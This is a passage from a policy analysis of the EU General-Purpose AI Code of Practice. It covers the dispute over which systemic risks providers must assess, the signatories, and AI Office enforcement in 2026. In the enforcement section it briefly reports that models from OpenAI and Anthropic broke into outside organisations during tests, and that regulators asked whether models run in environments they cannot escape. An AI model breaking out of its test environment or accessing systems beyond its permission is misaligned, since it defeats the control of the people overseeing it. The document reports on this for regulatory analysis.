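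## Which risks providers must assess, and the dispute over fundamental rights

Nearly all the safety duties described so far depend on one list. A signatory analyses and reduces only the systemic risks it has identified, outside evaluators test the model for those risks, and the Model Report explains why the company finds them acceptable. If a company concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the code doesn't require anyone to test for it. (Incident reporting is an exception, because the AI Act counts some infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents whatever the company's list contains.)

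All four texts had a short list of risks that every signatory must assess and a wider group that might also matter, depending on the model. Civil society groups and companies disagreed about which risks belonged on the short list and how easily a company could skip the others.

### What makes a risk "systemic"

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or harm to interests such as public safety and fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

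The dispute was over the meaning of "specific to". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only risks that arise because a model can do something weaker models cannot. Helping a novice make a biological weapon clearly qualifies, but discrimination may not, since even simple software can discriminate. On a broad reading, the phrase covers any serious harm that the most capable models can cause on a large scale, even if older models caused it too.

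### The first two drafts

Under Measure 6.1 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would treat six risks as systemic:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- the automated use of models for AI research, which could speed up AI development unpredictably;
- persuasion and manipulation, including large-scale disinformation and election interference;
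- large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies.

Signatories "may identify" other risks, such as major accidents or large-scale infringements of privacy. The chairs had not decided how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images (sexual images of real people, made or shared without their consent), and asked participants for advice. They also asked what should make a risk systemic.

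The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, proposed an answer to that last question in Commitment 3. Besides the legal definition, the drafters had considered how fast a harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. They had also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether somebody had already shown how to do so.

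This produced five "selected" risks. Automated AI research became part of "loss of human oversight", the new name for loss of control. Discrimination stayed on the list, but the chairs limited it to the model's own tendencies and excluded deliberate misuse. Their examples were biased models used in important automated decisions, and discriminatory patterns that spread from a model to the many products built on it.

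The chairs put privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images on a separate list of additional risks, but were inconsistent about whether signatories had to consider them. In one section signatories would "commit to considering" these risks, but in Commitment 7 they were only "invited to draw from" them.

In the same draft, the AI Office warned that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk has to be the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the code. That would have moved the decision from the independent chairs to the Commission.

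### How optional were the "optional" risks?

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs cut the compulsory list to four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They moved discrimination to Appendix 1.2, a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration" that also covered privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, intimate images, the environment and democratic processes.

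The chairs explained that they wanted the compulsory list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also said that some of the removed risks were serious, but better dealt with under other laws or the AI Act's rules on finished products.

Critics were only partly right to call the risks in Appendix 1.2 optional. Under Measure II.3.1, signatories "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk they can reasonably foresee from their model, if it is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, so a company that found such a risk would have had to assess it. But the company judged whether the condition applied, and had to consult the appendix only "as appropriate". The chairs also weakened the duty by referring to "additional risks that providers may choose to assess".

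This draft clearly weakened the treatment of discrimination. Its effect on privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images is less clear, because they had never been on the compulsory list. For them, "shall select" was firmer than "invited to draw from", but it came with a stricter condition.

The chairs also weakened the requirements for all risks outside the short list. The second draft required companies to set tiers for every risk they identified, including a tier at which they would consider the risk unacceptable. The third draft required this only for the four compulsory risks, so a company that chose to assess discrimination would no longer have had to set an unacceptable tier for it.

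### The campaign of March and April 2025

CDT published its analysis on 18 March, a week after the draft. It argued that the chairs had added a second condition that the legislators never intended. The model already had to be powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk, and now each risk also had to result from whatever made the model more advanced than others. CDT said the draft "actively dissuades" companies from assessing rights risks, because it gives them a reason to leave those risks out. CDT also complained that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, but Appendix 1.2 includes them.

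The legislators' letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen followed on 25 March. Soon afterwards, 5Rights Foundation and fifteen other signatories adopted its argument in a joint letter. The others included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz, Article 19, CDT Europe, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Writers' Council, Pour Demain, The Future Society and several individual academics. Pour Demain and The Future Society work mainly on the safety of advanced AI, so the protest did not come only from rights groups.

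The signatories asked Virkkunen to make sure the final code listed fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images among its types of systemic risk. They warned that the third draft would let companies choose whether to investigate these risks. They said this would also affect the rest of the code, because outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had selected, and the company could refuse to tell businesses that used its model about the others.

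The signatories also responded to an argument on the chairs' explanatory website that companies could comply most easily if the code followed safety frameworks many of them already used. According to the letter, all but one of the frameworks cited there failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content. If that is right, a code modelled on them would have the same gaps. The signatories suspected that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code so that more companies would sign, but they offered no direct evidence.

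Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) made a similar case in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 28 March. Laura Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT Europe, Laura Caroli helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser, and David Evan Harris teaches at Berkeley and also signed the joint letter. They quoted the chairs' summary of changes as evidence that the risks were now optional, but the quoted passage is about risk tiers and does not make the assessment itself optional.

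In its feedback of 1 April, BEUC accepted that the AI Act limited what the chairs could do, but thought the Act left them "ample margin" to protect consumers better.

### Does the AI Act support the narrow reading?

The wording of Article 3(65) supports the chairs on one point. The definition opens by requiring that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, whether its impact is significant because of the models' reach or because of the risk's effects. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argued that a rights risk can qualify simply because many people use a model, but that reading would make the opening requirement almost redundant.

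Recital 110, which explains systemic risk, is much better for the groups. It lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy alongside weapons and hacking. CDT pointed out that the Act also treats systemic risk as increasing with both a model's capabilities and its reach. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that the legislators deliberately took almost all of the recital from the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Caroli was in a good position to know this. The recital's origin matters because Article 56 requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account.

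A recital cannot override an article, and this one describes risks that deserve attention without stating that each is systemic in every model. But it is hard to believe that the legislators named discrimination as an example while intending a definition that would normally exclude it. "Specific to" can mean "characteristic of" or "closely connected with", not only "found nowhere else". The chairs treated hacking and manipulation as specific to advanced AI, although both existed long before it.

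Microsoft applied the narrow reading more consistently. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that harmful manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities either, because it depended heavily on how the model was built into a product. Microsoft added that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative products. The chairs gave nearly the same reasons for removing discrimination, yet they kept manipulation on the compulsory list. They may have thought that better models are more persuasive but not necessarily more biased.

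Some evidence suggests that bias can also get worse. CDT cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. Such a risk would count even under the narrow reading, because it grows with the model's capabilities. A finding about one dialect doesn't show that all discrimination behaves this way, but it is a good reason to make companies check whether it does.

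The Commission can also designate models below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk, based partly on how many people and businesses use them. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It would be strange to bring a model under the rules because of its reach and then let its provider disregard the harms that its reach makes serious.

### Could other laws do the job?

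The chairs' other argument was practical, and CDT answered it law by law:

- The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply only to certain kinds of product, so a product built on a powerful model may fall outside them. Even where they apply, the product's maker has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to models, but European data protection authorities decide case by case, and leave companies to choose among possible safeguards.
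- The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they run an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.

This shows that the other laws leave gaps, but it doesn't establish that a code on the most capable models should fill all of them. For example, which applicants an employer chooses depends on the recruitment software and the people using it as well as on the model. Microsoft reasonably argued that a model's developer cannot foresee all of this.

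But some flaws are easiest to find in the model itself. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute compared models to car engines, which regulators hold to a safety standard so that they don't have to certify every car built with the same engine. The comparison works better for a bias that appears in every product built on the model than for harm that arises in only one.

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case for checking the model, because companies can look for it in their training data. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues recalled that outsiders could find such material in LAION-5B, a well-known collection of images, only because anyone could search it. Most training data is secret, so usually only the model's provider can check and clean it. Even Microsoft, which wanted to limit what providers had to document about harmful training data, gave this material as an example of what companies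 could identify with more legal certainty at the model level.

### The final text: two routes to the list

Samwald, Bengio and their fellow chairs kept the same four risks on the compulsory list, now called "specified systemic risks", and did not put discrimination back on it. They also rewrote the procedure for finding other risks.

Under Measure 2.1 of the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues set out two routes. Every signatory must assess the four specified risks whatever its model is like. It must also go through a structured process:

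1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, based on five types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.
2. It analyses their characteristics, including their nature and what might cause them.
3. It identifies which of them are systemic risks of the model.

For the first step, the chairs provided examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and intimate images. Public mental health and concentration of power were new examples. Signatories must also consider what they know about similar models, past incidents, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel that advises the office. If the office published a warning about a neglected risk, signatories would therefore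 have to consider it.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Assessed if specific to high-impact capabilities | Considered in the process, assessed if systemic |
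| Privacy | Signatory may add it | Additional risk to consider | As for discrimination | As for discrimination |
| Child sexual abuse material and intimate images | Open question | Additional risk to consider | As for discrimination | As for discrimination |

The new process is stricter than Measure II.3.1. The five types now apply to every signatory, without the words "as appropriate". Each company must describe in its Model Report how it looked for risks of all five types, so a company that skipped fundamental rights would have to leave an obvious gap in the report or invent an explanation. Risk tiers are again the normal method for every risk identified, and a company may use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four.

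The chairs also added rights-related causes of systemic risk, including capabilities that could lead to "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". As the groups had asked, they recognised that reach can help make a risk systemic, but only as a "contributing" characteristic. The three "essential" characteristics come from Article 3(65), and the first is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The groups had objected to that phrase, and it remains, though it now comes at the end of a more thorough process.

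Harmful manipulation is the only specified risk whose description mentions fundamental rights. It covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, including by exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or religion. The description would not cover a biased model that rejects women's loan applications, because the model does not manipulate anyone.

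### A model that makes intimate images

Suppose a company is about to release a powerful model that can edit photographs. Its testers find that users can bypass the safeguards and turn an ordinary photo of a woman into a convincing nude.

The third draft did not include intimate images among the four compulsory risks. The company could hardly have called the risk unforeseeable, given the test results and the mention in Appendix 1.2. But it could have argued that "nudifying" apps built on weaker models had existed for years, so the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. If so, the code would not have required the company to develop a scenario for the risk, test for it further or bring in outside assessors. The company would only have had to document its selection of risks in the Model Report.

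Under the final text, the company would struggle to leave the risk off its initial list, because the chairs named intimate images as an example and the testers had produced some. (Strictly, "draw upon" does not mean that every example must go on the list.) It would then have to consider the three essential characteristics, and could try to use any of them to reject the risk:

- *Impact on the EU market.* The company could claim that the images harm individuals and not the market. This is a weak argument, because Article 3(65) expressly recognises that harm to fundamental rights can cause a significant impact.
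- *Spread across the value chain.* The company could claim that few people would misuse the model. This would be difficult if other businesses planned to build it into popular apps.
- *Specific to high-impact capabilities.* The company could repeat its argument about weaker models, and it might succeed.

The AI Office could reply that the new model needs only one photo, makes more realistic images and works much faster, so its advanced capabilities make the harm considerably worse. It could add that victims can rarely get such images removed everywhere, which matters because the final text counts irreversible harm as a contributing characteristic. That seems the better view. But if the new model was no better at this than the older apps, the company would have a fair case under the wording, even though the woman in the photograph would suffer the same harm.

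If the company accepts that the risk is systemic, the rest of the code applies, including outside testing unless the company is exempt. One exemption might let it use an older model as the "safe" reference for the new one, even if the older model produced such images just as easily, unless there were reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's own risks were unacceptable.

### The groups' verdict and the companies' practice

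WITNESS, which had criticised the third draft, welcomed the final text's "clearer, more comprehensive approach to defining systemic risk". It thought the change would stop companies from ignoring certain risks, and was glad the chairs had included threats to democracy and human rights. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI likewise interprets the five types as the basis on which signatories must compile their list. WITNESS was right that companies can no longer overlook these risks, but they can still reject a risk after considering it.

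The companies' published frameworks mostly focus on other dangers. In their joint letter of spring 2025, 5Rights Foundation and others singled out Meta and Google for leaving bias and discrimination out of theirs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 added harmful manipulation, but set no threshold for discrimination, privacy or intimate images.

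METR's sample framework (2025) has a similar emphasis. METR based it mainly on the code's safety chapter and wrote it for a developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". A company that pursued only that aim would probably give little space to privacy or discrimination. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with the code.

Companies may still test for these harms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for instance, reports tests for biased answers and prohibited sexual content. But companies usually treat such tests as ordinary product safety. When a company keeps a risk outside its Framework, it can choose how to test for it, needs no outside evaluator, and does not have to hold back a model that does badly.

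The public frameworks also don't show whether a signatory considered these risks and rejected them or never considered them properly. The signatory has to explain this in its Model Report to the AI Office, but not in the published summary.

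## Who signed the code, and how it has been enforced since August 2025

A company takes on these duties in full only if it signs the code. The Commission and the AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act.

The AI Office cannot fine a company just for breaking the code, because the Act allows fines only when a provider breaches the Act itself or fails to cooperate with the office. If a signatory released a model without the outside tests in Appendix 3.5, the office would have to argue that the company had not evaluated the model properly under Article 55. The office would have a fairly strong case, since the company had chosen the code as its way of meeting that article and would have to explain what it did instead.

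A provider that has not signed must convince the office by other means that it complies. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers, the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's own measures with those in the code, and warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The code is therefore a yardstick even for companies that rejected it, although they can argue that a different method works as well.

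### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission. Among them are the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and France's Mistral AI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Most of these smaller companies probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter doesn't affect them yet.

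Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach.

Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote the same month that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His complaint about uncertainty is weak, because Article 55 of the Act is much vaguer than the code, and Meta now has to work out for itself what the article requires. His complaint about scope is stronger, at least on access for outside researchers, which the Act does not mention. The Chinese company DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either.

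The choice makes more difference to some of the civil society demands than to others:

| Demand | Provider that signed the safety chapter | Provider that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment before release | Outside evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exemptions | Must evaluate the model, but may use its own staff |
| Researcher access | Free access for an "adequate number" of evaluators | No duty |
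| Whistleblower protection | EU directive, plus a duty to promote a healthy risk culture | EU directive |
| Serious incidents | Initial report within 2 to 15 days | Report "without undue delay" |
| Published safety documents | Summaries, if necessary | No duty |
| Range of risks | Four compulsory risks, and a set process for finding others | Any risk that meets the Act's definition |

All six demands fall under the safety chapter, which xAI signed, so its partial signature makes almost no difference to them. Meta's refusal to sign matters most for researchers, who cannot hold the company to the code's commitments on free access and safe harbour. It matters less for incident reporting, because the Act itself requires it and the AI Office could use the code's deadlines to interpret "undue delay".

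### A year of duties without enforcement

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates for compliance and enforcement. Models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply immediately, including GPT-5, which was released on 7 August. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026.

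*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that, for the year in between, the Commission planned to rely on "qualified alerts" about dangerous models from a panel of independent scientists. The plan can hardly have worked as intended, because when the Commission announced the start of enforcement at the end of July 2026, it said that the panel had only "recently" held its first meeting (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). During that year the AI Office mostly cooperated with companies. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes its approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

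The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 amended the Act but did not move the enforcement date for general-purpose models (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The Commission lists postponements only for high-risk AI systems, whose rules will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The companies that campaigned for a pause therefore got one for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

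### What the AI Office can do

Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sorts the new powers by article of the Act:

- Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and require the provider to give it access.
- Under Article 93, it can order corrective measures, which include taking a model off the market.
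- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incomplete or misleading information. This power matters because much of the code depends on the provider's own judgment, for example about whether a model counts as similarly safe or safer.

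Article 92 offers another route to independent assessment, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that procedural rules that took effect on 10 August 2026 govern how the Commission selects and appoints these experts, and by what technical means a provider must give access to its model. Unlike the evaluators in Appendix 3.5, these experts do not need a contract with the company, so a failed search for evaluators or a disagreement over terms would not prevent the test. But the Commission must first decide that a particular model deserves an evaluation, whereas the civil society groups wanted outside testing to be routine.

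### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission's list of signatories had only 22 companies, including xAI, so the office almost certainly questioned several that had not signed. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

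Several of the questions concerned the civil society demands. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked what access companies gave to external evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after its release. The question about recommendations is particularly useful because the AI Office can use it to recover some information that companies no longer have to record. In the third draft, the chairs had dropped the duty to record disagreements between a company and its outside assessors.

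Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the office was also asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reported. The question had become urgent because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. In October, the office also sent both companies further requests about those incidents.

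On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the research exemption protect the companies?

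The lawyers who doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents rely on its general exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If the exemption applies, the code's references to a model's development may not help the AI Office much, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. The Commission would have a better case if the model involved later went on sale in the EU, or if the incident revealed a weakness that also affected models already on sale.

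A broad reading of the exemption would do more damage to the reporting of incidents during development than to the demand for independent assessment before release. Under the code, a company must complete that assessment by the time it places the model on the market, so the AI Office can treat missing tests as a fault in the release.

On 9 October, Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it will have to defend that view in detail, and possibly in court.

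### Staff and political pressure

Some members of the European Parliament thought the AI Office was too passive. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's rapporteurs, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, as saying enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

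The AI Office is short of specialists. Before it gained its powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and the New York Times reported about the same number in September. Academics and civil society groups had asked for 100. If the safety rules cover 5 to 15 companies, as the drafters expected, 40 people is about three to eight per company. That is enough to read a Model Report carefully, but probably not to test several new models at once while investigating a serious incident.

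The office has outside help. Two of the scientific panel's 60 members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, chaired working groups that wrote the code. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

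Civil society has a more formal role now than it did during the drafting. In November, members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents both companies and non-commercial groups, elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). She had been among the sharpest critics of the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights. The forum can advise the Commission but cannot order an investigation.

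The European Commission has also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a long interpretation of Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The paper considers the purpose of each measure as well as its wording, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on how companies should divide responsibility, and gives less space to the measure on a healthy risk culture, which contains what remains of the whistleblower provisions.

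### Verdicts on the final text

Civil society groups disagreed about how good the final code was. WITNESS gave it a mixed verdict, while ALLAI objected to letting companies decide for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable, a basic feature of the code.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, considered that the code goes beyond existing industry practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute had complained that the third draft mostly described what companies were already doing. Whether the final text goes further depends on the provision. Its rules on publication require no more than companies were already doing, but its fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, and free access for outside researchers to a version of a model with few safeguards, went well beyond what most companies had promised.

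CCIA Europe complained that signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign. This was more plausible in 2025, when refusing to sign carried little immediate risk. Since August 2026, companies that have not signed have had to answer the AI Office's questions without an agreed standard to cite.

### How the code could change

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office is responsible for encouraging and facilitating reviews of the code, particularly as technical standards emerge. The Commission would then have to assess whether any revised version was adequate.

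In September 2026, the Commission's page on the code still showed the July 2025 text, with no announcement of a successor. Work on a revision may begin well before any announcement, and the meaning of the existing text can change in the meantime. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure companies apply the code consistently. This is a sensible way to settle practical questions, but it also gives companies a regular chance to discuss the code's meaning with the regulator. Civil society groups objected to a similar arrangement during the drafting.

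The groups' most visible demand in autumn 2026 was for enforcement. In November they urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, Uuk reports. That priority is reasonable, since stricter wording would achieve little if the AI Office did not enforce the current text. Several requests from the drafting period could still go into a revision of the code, including WITNESS's call for third-party assessment by default and ALLAI's proposal that companies show what public benefit justifies a risk. Some members of Parliament want new rules on liability for harm caused by AI, which would need legislation.

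Rights groups have made some progress outside the code. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. Because the ban covers systems, it clearly applies to a company that offers an image generator as its own product, but less clearly to one that only supplies the model. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI must assess the service's risks to fundamental rights. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, argues that this does not replace the AI Act, because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train their models.

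When the European Commission announced enforcement, it listed "threats to fundamental rights" among the large-scale risks that providers must address, alongside the code's four compulsory ones. A press release cannot add a fifth compulsory risk to the code, but this one suggests that the AI Office would question a company that left fundamental rights out of its risk assessment, even under the present text.

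Companies could refuse to sign a stricter version of the code, just as they could in 2025. The Commission has more leverage now because it can investigate and fine those that refuse, but how much more depends on whether companies expect it to use those powers.
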